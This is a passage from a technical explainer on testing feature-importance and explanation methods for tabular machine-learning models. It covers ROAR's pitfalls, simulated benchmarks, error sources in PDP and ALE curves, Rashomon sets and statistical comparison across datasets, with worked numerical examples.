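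Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, argue that a better ROAR score need not mean a better explanation of the model. Their counterexample uses two fair coins, with the first coin as the label. Suppose a badly trained model uses only the second coin. A faithful explanation ranks the second coin on top, so ROAR deletes that coin and retrains the model. The retrained model uses the first coin and makes no mistakes, which gives the faithful explanation the worst possible score. A rule that ranks the first coin on top regardless of the model gets the best possible score.

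They also blurred heat maps before scoring them. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model, yet Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the average score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such confounds. This alone doesn't show that the scores are unreliable, because averaging repeated noisy measurements also adds no information but still gives a better estimate.

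A simpler control is more convincing. Song and colleagues randomly deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted a single rectangle. Neither deletion depended on a model, so ROAR gives blocky maps better scores whatever their content. A random baseline should therefore remove patches of the same shape as the heat map does. Tabular data has no such shapes, but the two-coin problem still fully applies to it.

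### Finding the relevant features

With simulated data, an analyst can check the top of a ranking without removing any features. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, did this for SAGE, which divides up the model's loss, and for Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of its predictions. They drew 100 random resamples of the rows from each of four synthetic datasets. In every resample, they checked whether the $k$ highest-ranked features were the relevant ones, where $k$ is the true number of relevant features.

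The results depended heavily on the number of cases in the rarer class per feature. With XGBoost and 100 such cases per feature, every method rarely or never found the right six features. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects found them most of the time, while mean absolute SHAP values still rarely did. The models separated the two classes perfectly on test data in both settings, so an importance method can pick the wrong features even when the model predicts perfectly.

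A stable list of features can also be wrong. For logistic regression with about five cases per feature, no method consistently found the right features, but a greedy search still picked nearly the same ones each time. It scored 0.88 on a stability scale where 1 means identical choices.

These thresholds probably won't carry over to other problems. The four datasets came from only two generating processes, and Wallsberger and colleagues gave every method the number of features to pick, which an analyst with real data does not know.

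### Simulated answers depend on the definition of importance

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) gives the main technical argument for simulation. Exact conditional Shapley values require the model's average prediction given the values of every possible subset of features. On real data an analyst can only estimate these averages, often from very few similar rows, but in a simulation the analyst knows the distribution of the data. The analyst can also raise the correlation between features without changing anything else.

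The right answer still depends on which kind of importance the method estimates. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) give an example in which the outcome is $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent and standard normal. A third feature, $Q$, is a stand-in for $Z$. If their correlation is 0.9, the correct answers are as follows.

| Kind of importance | $Z$ | $W$ | $Q$ |
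|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: the average outcome depends on the feature | yes | yes | no |
| Marginal: fall in squared error from using it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional: rise in squared error from losing it when the others remain | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley: average contribution over all subsets | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

A positive score for $Q$ is correct for conditional SAGE but wrong for LOCO. A benchmark that recorded only which features appear in the formula would count SAGE's 0.135 as a mistake and a perfect marginal ranking as a complete failure.

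Yasenov and Adams-Cohen then compared six prediction methods by how well their importance scores recovered these targets. Two were tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take the training rows as context and predict new rows without further training. The others were three boosted-tree programs and elastic net, a penalized linear model. The 48 scenarios varied the number of rows, the number of features, the correlation and the shape of the outcome, with 50 simulated datasets for each. The table gives averages for outcomes made of curved single-feature effects.

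| Target and score | Two foundation models | Three boosted-tree programs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal: share of selected features that are truly important | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| Conditional: rank correlation with the true scores | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| Shapley: rank correlation with the true scores | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

The lead in the first row is hard to interpret because the single-feature boosted models reused settings tuned for all the features together, to save computation, and this can make them overfit. In scenarios where only interactions mattered, every marginal score should have been zero, but the absolute scores summed to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the outcome's variance for the boosted trees and about 0.07 and 0.32 times for the foundation models. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen acknowledge that separate tuning could change the comparison. The foundation models also did worse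 in one hard setting, with strong correlation, 50 features and only interactions. LOCO identified 67% and 57% of the important features with the foundation models, compared with an average of 75% with the boosted trees.

Elastic net picked 36.5% of the important features by LOCO when only interactions mattered. Guessing would have given about 35%. LOCO is not to blame for this. A linear model can't represent a product, so removing one of the factors really does make no difference to it. In symbols, with $\psi$ for the true importance in the population, $\phi$ for the importance in the fitted models and $\hat\phi$ for the estimate,

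$$\psi - \hat\phi = \underbrace{(\psi - \phi)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(\phi - \hat\phi)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The study measures only the sum, so a perfectly faithful explanation can fail this kind of recovery test because the model it explains is poor.

### Comparing programs with each other

Some errors come from software. Burk and colleagues compared their R package, xplainfi, with other programs that calculate the same scores. On simulated data with normally distributed features, the programs gave almost identical relative scores for permutation importance and its conditional version, except for one package that measures error on a different scale.

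On the bike rental data, the packages still gave matching scores for ordinary permutation importance, but two of them gave different conditional importance scores for the year and working-day features. Both redraw a feature as if it were normally distributed, which makes little sense for categories stored as whole numbers, and they probably implement the redrawing differently. One package's marginal SAGE scores also differed from the others'.

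Programs can agree and still return something other than what the user expects, so it helps to check their output against a hand calculation. In the earlier simulation from Burk and colleagues, the outcome is $2x_1 + x_3$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8. The best refit without $x_1$ raises the mean squared error by $4(1 - 0.8^2) = 1.44$, and the best refit without $x_3$ raises it by 1. With a random forest and one of the package's significance tests switched on, the package prints LOCO scores of 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_3$, with confidence intervals of 1.05 to 1.29 and 0.66 to 0.82. Each score is below its own interval, and each interval is below the calculated value.

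The likely reason is that this option reports the median of the row-by-row differences in loss, while the interval is for the median of their pairwise averages. For the square of a standard normal variable, the mean is 1, the median is 0.45 and the median pairwise average is 0.69, which fits the output for $x_3$. This may be intentional, but a user who took 0.50 for the rise in mean squared error would underestimate it by half.

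### Using a readable model as the black box

An analyst can remove the model error by explaining a model whose workings are visible. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained an explainable boosting machine to detect past heart attacks among 442,067 survey respondents. This type of model adds up one curve per feature and some terms for pairs of features, so an analyst can read its importances exactly. They then ran explanation software on the model as if its workings were hidden.

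They scored the rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, the share of feature pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The last column below converts $\tau$ into the share in the right order, ignoring ties.

| Explanation | Model explained | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | The readable model | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | The readable model | 0.870 | 93.5% |
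| LIME, any number of samples | The readable model | about 0.63 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 | 94% |

KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any model by sampling, ranked about one in seven pairs of features in the wrong order with 25 samples. More samples halved that error rate, so much of the initial error was noise. LIME did not improve with more samples, so noise can't explain its errors. LIME's top ten features and the true top ten had a Jaccard index (shared features divided by all features on either list) of 0.45, or about six features in common.

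Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute LIME's result to the estimator, but part of the gap may arise because LIME's weights and the model's own importances need not measure the same quantity. KernelSHAP's ranking could also differ from the model's own, even with unlimited samples, because SHAP splits each pair term between its two features. The TreeSHAP figure is less informative than the others because it compares an explanation of one model with the importances of another. A cleaner check would calculate the readable model's exact SHAP values by hand and use those as the known answer.

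### Four sources of error in a curve

Effect curves have a known answer too when the data come from a simulation. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of a PDP or ALE curve into four parts. Let $m$ be the true average outcome given the features, $f$ the trained model, and $\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_f$ the curve that an analyst calculates from $n$ rows. At any value of the feature, the expected squared error is

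$$\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PD}_f] - \mathrm{PD}_m}_{\text{model bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_f - \mathrm{PD}_f]}_{\text{estimation bias}}\Big)^2 + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_f \mid f]\big)}_{\text{model variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}_f \mid f)\big]}_{\text{estimation variance}}.$$

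Model bias is the learning method's systematic error, and model variance is how much the fitted model would change with a different training sample. Only the two estimation terms affect how accurately the curve describes the black-box model.

For a PDP, estimation bias is zero if the rows were not used in training. Estimation variance is the variance of the individual rows' curves divided by $n$. For a centered PDP, this variance is zero when the feature has no interactions. In the house-price model, every row's curve for floor area is a line of slope 2, so ten houses give the same centered curve as a million. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal features, each row's curve for $x_1$ is a line of slope $x_2$. With 100 rows, the PDP at $x_1 = 2$ has a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.2.

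ALE needs more data, because each interval uses only the rows inside it. With $K$ intervals of equal size, the variance within intervals scales with $K/n$ instead of $1/n$. Empty or wide intervals also add bias.

Heiß and colleagues simulated three settings. In one, the outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$ plus noise, and the first two features have a correlation of 0.9. They trained a well-tuned XGBoost model on 1,000 rows and calculated the PDP of $x_1$ on another 250. The PDP's mean squared error was 0.301, of which 0.289 was squared bias. For a smooth additive model with pair terms, the error was 0.009. With eight times as much data, XGBoost's error fell to 0.180, almost all of it still squared bias.

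This is probably because the PDP uses unrealistic combinations of feature values, like the impossible houses. The ALE curve largely avoids such combinations, and its error with the smaller sample was 0.047. So a PDP can describe an XGBoost model accurately and still describe the process poorly.

### Training data or holdout data

Analysts disagree about whether to calculate curves on training rows or held-out ones, because a model may behave unusually on rows it has fitted too closely. In the simulations, using training rows caused no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models, and the number of rows mattered more. The table gives the total variance of the curves for one interacting feature in another simulated setting, with XGBoost and 1,250 rows in all. Cross-validation here means fitting five models, each on four fifths of the data, calculating each one's curve on the remaining fifth,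 and averaging the five curves.

| Curve and model | All rows for both training and curve | 80% for training, 20% for curve | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP, well-tuned model | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PDP, overfitted model | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, well-tuned model | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted model | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

Heiß and colleagues conclude that using training rows is safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative when the model may overfit. They tested two kinds of model on a few features, so the conclusion is tentative for datasets with many features.

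This advice is also about estimating the true curve of the process. The cross-validated curve averages five models, none of which is the one in use. A lender making a claim about its own model should calculate the curve from that model, using as many rows as possible from the population the claim covers. The advice does not apply to permutation importance, because that depends on the model's loss, which is misleadingly low on the training rows when the model is overfitted.

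### Averaging models before explaining them

Model variance is also a problem for importance scores. An analyst can reduce it by training several models and either averaging their importance scores or averaging their predictions and explaining the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second method is usually better for LOCO and SAGE if the aim is to learn about the process that generated the data.

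Suppose the true LOCO score of a feature is 0.76. Imperfect training adds 0.10 to the full model's error and 0.30 to the error of the model without the feature, so the estimate comes out at 0.96. Averaging the scores of ten such models still gives about 0.96, because they all overshoot in the same way. Averaging predictions makes both models more accurate. For $B$ models whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$, and squared error as the loss, Paillard and colleagues derive

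$$\text{error of the combined model's score} \approx \Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\Big) \times \text{error of the averaged scores},$$

up to the noise from a finite test set. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, and the estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.87. The formula assumes that averaging leaves the models' shared bias unchanged and that this bias cancels out of the LOCO difference, which won't hold exactly when the learner handles the smaller set of features much worse.

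Simulations with three standard test functions supported the result for random forests and small neural networks. Explaining the combined model brought LOCO and SAGE scores closer to the true ones and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Conditional permutation importance barely improved. It compares the same model on real and altered inputs, so most of the model's excess error cancels.

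Paillard and colleagues also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank. A combination of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for single models. The combined model gave clearly positive LOCO scores to two proteins that earlier research links to insulin and body fat, while the averaged scores for these proteins were hard to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows the correct ranking of the proteins, so this is only evidence that the combined model's scores are plausible.

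Averaging models is a mistake when the claim is about one black box, however accurate the result. If a lender scores applicants with a single XGBoost model, an explanation of ten combined models describes a model the lender does not use.

### Whether synthetic answers carry over

A method that passes these tests by recovering simple formulas from clean data may still fail on real models. Some evidence supports this concern. The packages that Burk and colleagues compared agreed on simulated features but disagreed on the bike data. In Selbæk and Hammer's study, SHAP scored below PDP on the synthetic designs with independent features but above it on nearly all the real datasets. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used only normally distributed features and gave SAGE the features' true distribution, which no analyst has for real data.

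Failing a simulation test is more informative than passing one. If a method can't find six relevant features in a simulation where the model predicts perfectly, there is little reason to trust the features it lists on messier data with a similar number of cases. Passing is evidence only that the method works under conditions like those simulated.

More realistic simulations help somewhat. Liu and colleagues show how to turn a real dataset into a similar synthetic one, though the copy keeps only the patterns that the chosen distribution can represent. Chen and colleagues kept real gene measurements and simulated only the drug response, which preserves the correlations between genes. The heart attack survey had real features and real outcomes, but the model had to be readable. A black box may contain interactions among many features that a readable model leaves out.

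An analyst can also add a known effect to the real model. Suppose the lender's model outputs log-odds, and the analyst wraps it in a program that adds 0.5 when an applicant has more than three credit cards. Partial dependence and marginal SHAP values are additive in the model, so above three cards, the PDP for the number of cards should be exactly 0.5 higher than the original model's, before centering. The other features' SHAP values should not change. If those values change, the cause is a coding error or sampling noise. The size of the change shows how large a real effect must be before the software can detect it. This check uses the real model and real applications, but the answer is known only for the added effect.

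## Repeating the test across datasets, models and random seeds

The lender has to test only one explanation of one model, so its own applications are all the evidence it needs. A researcher who claims that SHAP curves describe models better than partial dependence curves is making a claim that covers datasets and models nobody has tried yet. One dataset can't support that claim, however many rows it has, so the researcher has to repeat the whole test on many datasets and several kinds of model.

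### Choosing datasets, models and splits

The datasets should differ in the traits that affected earlier results: the number of rows and features, correlation, interactions, and the share of columns with only two values. Selbæk and Hammer publish the sizes and two-valued shares of their 13 datasets but not the correlations, on which their main conclusion depends. They also excluded datasets dominated by two-valued columns, which limits where their results apply. One of these contained credit applicants, so a lender with many two-valued columns can't assume that their ranking of methods holds for its data.

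Real datasets differ in many ways at once, so a study also needs simulated ones, in which the analyst can change one trait at a time. Selbæk and Hammer varied interactions only among independent features, and varied correlation only with a fixed, modest amount of interaction, so their simulations never combine strong correlation with strong interactions. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) used every combination of two logical rules, four correlations and three levels of label noise, giving 24 datasets with two features each. Under one rule, the label depends only on $x_1$. Without noise, a random forest classified these data perfectly at every correlation, but its built-in importance for $x_2$ rose from 0.16 at zero correlation to 0.39 at 0.9 and 0.51 at 1. A single decision tree was equally accurate but gave $x_2$ no importance at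 any correlation. The study had to vary both the correlation and the kind of model to show that the importance given to $x_2$ depends on both.

Tuning matters too, because a badly tuned model may be harder to explain for reasons unrelated to the explanation method. Selbæk and Hammer retuned each of their four model families on the training rows of every split. The training rows, the model's random seed and, for methods such as KernelSHAP, the random samples used to compute the explanation also vary from run to run. Changing all three together shows the total variation. To find out where it comes from, the analyst has to change one at a time.

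### Thirteen datasets are thirteen cases

With 13 datasets, four model families and 20 splits, each explanation method gets 1,040 scores. These are not 1,040 independent pieces of evidence, since the 20 splits reuse the same rows and the four models learn from the same data. Suppose that two methods' scores differ by an amount that varies across datasets with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and within a dataset with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. For $N$ datasets with $m$ scores each, the variance of the average difference is at least

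$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}.$$

More splits shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.12, the standard error with 13 datasets is about $0.12/\sqrt{13} = 0.033$. An analyst who treated all 1,040 scores as independent would calculate $0.12/\sqrt{1040} = 0.004$. A difference of 0.03 would then look like eight standard errors when it is less than one. Running 100 splits instead of 20 leaves the standard error at about 0.033, while doubling the number of datasets cuts it to 0.024.

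*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) also points out that, when comparing prediction methods, the sample size is the number of datasets, and resampling within a dataset only makes that dataset's score more reliable. Selbæk and Hammer's tests follow this rule, but their averages are easy to misread because the interval of ±0.007 around PDP's average $R^2$ of 0.702 covers only the variation between splits. Their $p$-value of 0.005 for SHAP's average lead of 0.096 over PDP implies that the lead has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across datasets, which gives the average lead a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.16.

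Even 13 may be slightly too high, because two of the datasets, one on red wine quality and one on white, contain the same 11 measurements. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, a 2017 paper on testing with several datasets, warns that evaluation sets reflecting very similar phenomena may only complicate a comparison. Averaging the two wine results into one case would be safer.

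The same arithmetic gives the number of datasets a study needs. With a standard deviation of 0.12, about 13 datasets are enough to detect a true difference of 0.10 four times out of five. Detecting a difference of 0.05 equally often takes nearly 50 datasets.

### Paired tests and several comparisons

Some datasets are hard for every method, so a good test compares two methods on the same dataset, split and seed and analyzes the differences. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommends this pairing because it allows a study to detect smaller differences with the same number of runs. If each method's scores vary across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.19, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, the paired differences have a standard deviation of

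$$\sqrt{0.19^2 + 0.19^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.19^2} = 0.12.$$

Unpaired, the figure would be 0.27.

The usual paired $t$-test tests whether the average difference is zero. Demšar objects that it requires roughly normal differences unless there are at least about 30 datasets, and that one extreme dataset can dominate the result. He also objects that a gain of 0.05 may not mean the same thing on two problems. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the sum of ranks for wins with the sum for losses. In his example, tuning a decision-tree program raised its score on ten of 14 datasets, lowered it on two and left two unchanged. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and the result is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum does not exceed the critical value of 21.

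The average gain in that example is 0.016, and half of it comes from two datasets. If the largest gain had instead been a loss of 0.5, the average would have been −0.025, suggesting that tuning does harm. The rank sums would have been 79 and 26, still in favor of tuning but no longer significant. Using ranks is a better way to handle a disastrous case than leaving it out, which is what Selbæk and Hammer did with the telescope data.

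Comparing four explanation methods in pairs takes six tests, and if the methods were all equally good, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level could be about 26%. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest $p$-value by six, the next by five and so on, and raises any corrected value that is smaller than the one before it to match. The correction raises the $p$-value for SHAP's lead over PDP from 0.005 to 0.019. *Beyond IID* (2026), a comparison of 27 prediction methods on 142 datasets, first uses a Friedman test to check for any difference among the methods, then runs 351 paired Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. A common alternative compares the methods' average ranks, but then the result for two methods can depend on which other methods are included.

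A study with few datasets may be unable to reach significance in a rank test, whatever its results. If one method wins on all $n$ datasets, the two-sided $p$-value is $2/2^n$, which is 0.063 for five datasets and 0.031 for six. After correction for six comparisons, a method that wins on every dataset needs at least eight datasets to reach significance.

An average and a $p$-value still don't show where a method works. The report should also give the number of wins and list the difference for each dataset next to that dataset's traits. SHAP beat PDP on 12 of 13 real datasets, which would happen by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 if the methods were equally likely to win. This finding doesn't depend on the assumptions of the $t$-test. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) estimates the number of datasets on which an effect exists. Counting the significant results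 can be misleading. In one of the paper's comparisons, there was evidence of an effect on many more datasets than the count suggested.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Repeating a test also raises a problem that more datasets can't solve. Several models may predict one dataset equally well and use different features. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and the set of nearly best models is known as the Rashomon set:

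$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{f : \text{loss}(f) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,\text{loss}(f^*)\},$$

where $f^*$ is the best model of the chosen kind and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) gives the simplest case, two perfectly collinear features, where one good model relies on the first and another on the second.

The house-price example shows how the problem grows with correlation. Consider all linear models whose squared error is at most 5% above the minimum of 1. If a model gives floor area a slope of $a$ instead of 2, the room count can make up for part of the change, and the error rises by only $(a-2)^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between area and rooms. The slopes can therefore take these values:

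| Feature | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1.49 to 2.51 | 0.41 to 3.59 |
| Location | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| Rooms | −0.51 to 0.51 | −1.59 to 1.59 |

At a correlation of 0.9, area ranks first, location second and rooms last in every model in the set. At 0.99, rooms rank first and area last in some models. This disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about house prices from one fitted model. It is not an error in the explanation method, because each model's slopes are a faithful explanation of that model.

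The usual remedy is to report the range or distribution of a feature's importance over the whole set, as *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes. This can take a lot of computation, but a modest sample of models may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On a bank dataset, Kendall's $\tau$ between the single tree's ranking and the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22, so more pairs of features were in the opposite order than in the same order. With 100 trees, $\tau$ was 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, $\tau$ was 0.71 with the single tree and 0.89 with 100 trees.

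### Does the type of model determine the explanation?

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, argues that much of the disagreement between models' explanations depends on the hypothesis class, the type of function a model can represent, such as a tree ensemble or a linear formula. The study trained four tree ensembles and a logistic regression on 24 datasets with three seeds each. It then compared the models' SHAP rankings for each test case where all five models predicted the same label, about 68% of cases. The rank correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. Over all pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5.

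On a census dataset about income, XGBoost's explanations mostly named marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's named education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would react differently to the two lists, although the relationship column in the first list can also reveal sex through values such as "husband" and "wife".

The study made 93,510 comparisons, ten pairs of models for each of 9,351 cases. The two averages differ by 0.261, and resampling the comparisons gives an interval of 0.257 to 0.265 for this gap, but that interval treats the scores as independent. A second analysis allows the average agreement to vary between datasets and estimates the standard deviation of that variation at 0.27. But it assumes the gap is the same in every dataset, so it can't show how precisely the study measured the gap. The direction of the gap is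 much more certain than its size, since the gap was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets.

Thackshanaramana regards a smaller experiment as the central result. With identical splits of 20 datasets, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings don't sample rows or columns, so changing the seed normally changes nothing. If the experiment used those defaults, as the main study did, the two XGBoost models were identical. Comparing XGBoost with another boosted-tree program is fairer, and in the main study those pairs agreed at 0.71 to 0.73. Random forests agreed with boosted trees at only about 0.6, although both are tree ensembles.

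Neural networks fit the theory worst. Two neural networks agreed with each other at 0.552, only slightly more than a neural network and a tree ensemble did, at 0.509. Thackshanaramana attributes this low agreement to random variation in training and acknowledges that the theory doesn't cover such variation.

The models were also less equivalent than the title suggests. Two models can assign the same label even if one outputs a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99, and the logistic regression was less accurate on average (79.2%, against 81.8% to 82.7% for the tree ensembles). A linear formula also can't represent an interaction that a tree has learned. A faithful method should return different explanations for different functions. In practice, the choice of model also determines the reasons that applicants will receive.

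### Metamorphic tests

When two models' explanations differ, an analyst wants to know whether the models themselves behave differently. Metamorphic testing, a software-engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown, checks relations that should hold between several outputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* applies it to SHAP and LIME. From 85 candidate models, the study kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best: 16 boosted-tree models for California house prices, and 27 tree ensembles of various kinds for wine quality. It then shifted features by a fixed amount and checked five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed. The second and third rows count only the pairs of models to which the relation applies.

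| Expected relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
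| Shifting features with almost no importance has almost no effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Effects of the top two features are in proportion to their importance | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third row is the most relevant to the question. When two models' explanations named different top features, the models' behavior usually failed to match those explanations. The failure rates are close to the 75% expected if each model's response were a coin toss. The study infers that differences between explanations often come from the explainer rather than the models. This result rests on a small part of the data, because the explanations disagreed for only 10% to 12% of pairs under SHAP and at most 3% under LIME.

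SHAP, at least, may also fail these tests because the relations, like the infidelity metric, treat an attribution as a slope. In the house-price model, a fixed shift in floor area always changes the predicted price twice as much as the same shift in location. But the exact SHAP value of location is larger than that of area for about 30% of houses, those with a nearly average area or an unusual location. The test would count those correct explanations as failures. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* rightly treats a violation as a reason to investigate. Analysts can avoid the problem by moving each feature from its actual value to its average, which is closer to what a SHAP value describes.

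### Stability depends on the model and the method together

Gan, Zikry and Allen's *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) is one of the broadest stability studies of global explanations. They applied 14 importance methods to tabular data, retrained the models on 100 random splits of each dataset, and compared the resulting rankings. One of their measures, average overlap, takes the share of features that two rankings have in common in first place, then in the top two, and so on down to a chosen depth, and averages these shares. If one ranking is area, location, rooms and the other is location, area, rooms, the three shares are 0, 1 and 1, and the average overlap is 0.67.

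Rankings were often unstable even when predictions were stable. On one DNA dataset, permutation importance for a random forest scored over 0.9 for stability, while every other method scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable in every case, and more accurate models did not have significantly more stable rankings. Simple models had no consistent advantage either.

Scores from different datasets are hard to compare because chance agreement depends on the number of features. Two random rankings of seven features have an expected average overlap of 0.43 in their top five. With 4,088 features, as in one of the study's gene datasets, the expected value is below 0.001. Each split also produces a new model, so a ranking may change because the model did. This instability is evidence against a claim about the process behind the data, but it doesn't show that any ranking is unfaithful to its own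 model.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Position*, argue that stability is a property of a model and an explanation method together. They trained three image networks on chest X-rays and produced heat maps early and late in training, but only for the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. They then measured the area highlighted in both the early and late maps as a share of the area highlighted in either.

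| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network according to one method, and DenseNet201 according to the other. Results from one dataset and three networks show that the methods can disagree, but not how often they do. High overlap isn't clearly desirable, because the networks' weights changed between the two stages and a faithful map may have to change with them.

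Elangovan and Ting ask researchers either to test several explanation methods or to limit the claim to the one they used. They don't require the methods to agree. The same applies to tabular data, where "this model's explanations are stable" is too broad a claim if researchers have only shown that the model's mean absolute SHAP values are stable.

### What 32 datasets show about local explanations

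*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) covers more datasets than most studies of explanations. The researchers trained logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost on 32 classification datasets. They explained single predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. For each dataset, they chose up to five cases per class that all three models got right, and up to five that all three got wrong, and used the same cases throughout.

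Explanation quality was only weakly related to the models' accuracy. Pereira and colleagues conclude that dataset complexity and feature distributions seem to matter most. The scores also tended to change with the number of features, most strongly for the complexity metric, with a correlation of 0.71. Part of that correlation comes from the metric's formula, because its maximum is the logarithm of the number of features. It can reach 7.5 on the dataset with the most features (1,776), but only 1.4 on one with four.

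The sampling budget could explain more of it. KernelSHAP used 200 samples per explanation on every dataset, too few to estimate 1,776 attributions. If explanations get worse as the number of features grows, the cause may be the fixed budget rather than the data. Feature ablation's average faithfulness scores, between 0.81 and 0.94 for correctly predicted cases, are also inflated, because the metric changes features and measures the effect on the prediction, which is nearly how feature ablation computes its explanations.

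None of these scores measures a global explanation, and about ten correctly predicted cases from a two-class dataset are too few to build one. The finding about accuracy probably carries over to global explanations, because it agrees with what Gan and colleagues found for global rankings. Whether the errors of the local explanations carry over depends on how the analyst combines them. Random errors in SHAP values mostly cancel when the analyst averages signed values into a curve, but not in mean absolute SHAP, because taking absolute values makes every error positive. In the house-price model, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 would raise the importance of rooms from 0 to 0.40, half of location's true score of 0.80, and explaining more houses would not reduce it.

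## Testing on populations the explanation was not built from

A test repeated on 13 or 32 datasets still scores each explanation on the population it was built from. If two features are correlated in that population, as number of rooms and floor area are, every one of these tests can fail to detect that an explanation credits the wrong feature.

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, give the extreme case. Two features are perfectly correlated, the black box uses one of them, and the explanation names the other:

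$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_2 \ge 0], \qquad g(x) = \mathbb{1}[x_1 \ge 0].$$

The two rules agree on every case, so $g$ has perfect fidelity however many test rows the analyst collects. In a population where the features are independent and each is positive half the time, the rules agree on 50% of cases, the same as chance. For normally distributed features with mean 0 and correlation $\rho$, the agreement is $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is 95% at a correlation of 0.99, 86% at 0.9 and 67% at 0.5.

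The house-price surrogate that uses rooms in place of area behaves the same way. Its $R^2$ falls from 0.85 when the correlation between rooms and area is 0.9 to 0.27 when the correlation is 0.5. With no correlation, its $R^2$ is −0.45, which is worse than always predicting the average price.

### A test on two states, two districts and two counties

In 2020, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on real records, against the methods of that time. The data covered 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, 19,000 students in two school districts, and 22,000 hospital patients in two California counties. The black-box models predicted new crimes, on-time graduation and diabetes. For each dataset, the team picked one of the two places at random, built explanations there, and measured the share of labels on which the explanation and the black box agreed in both places.

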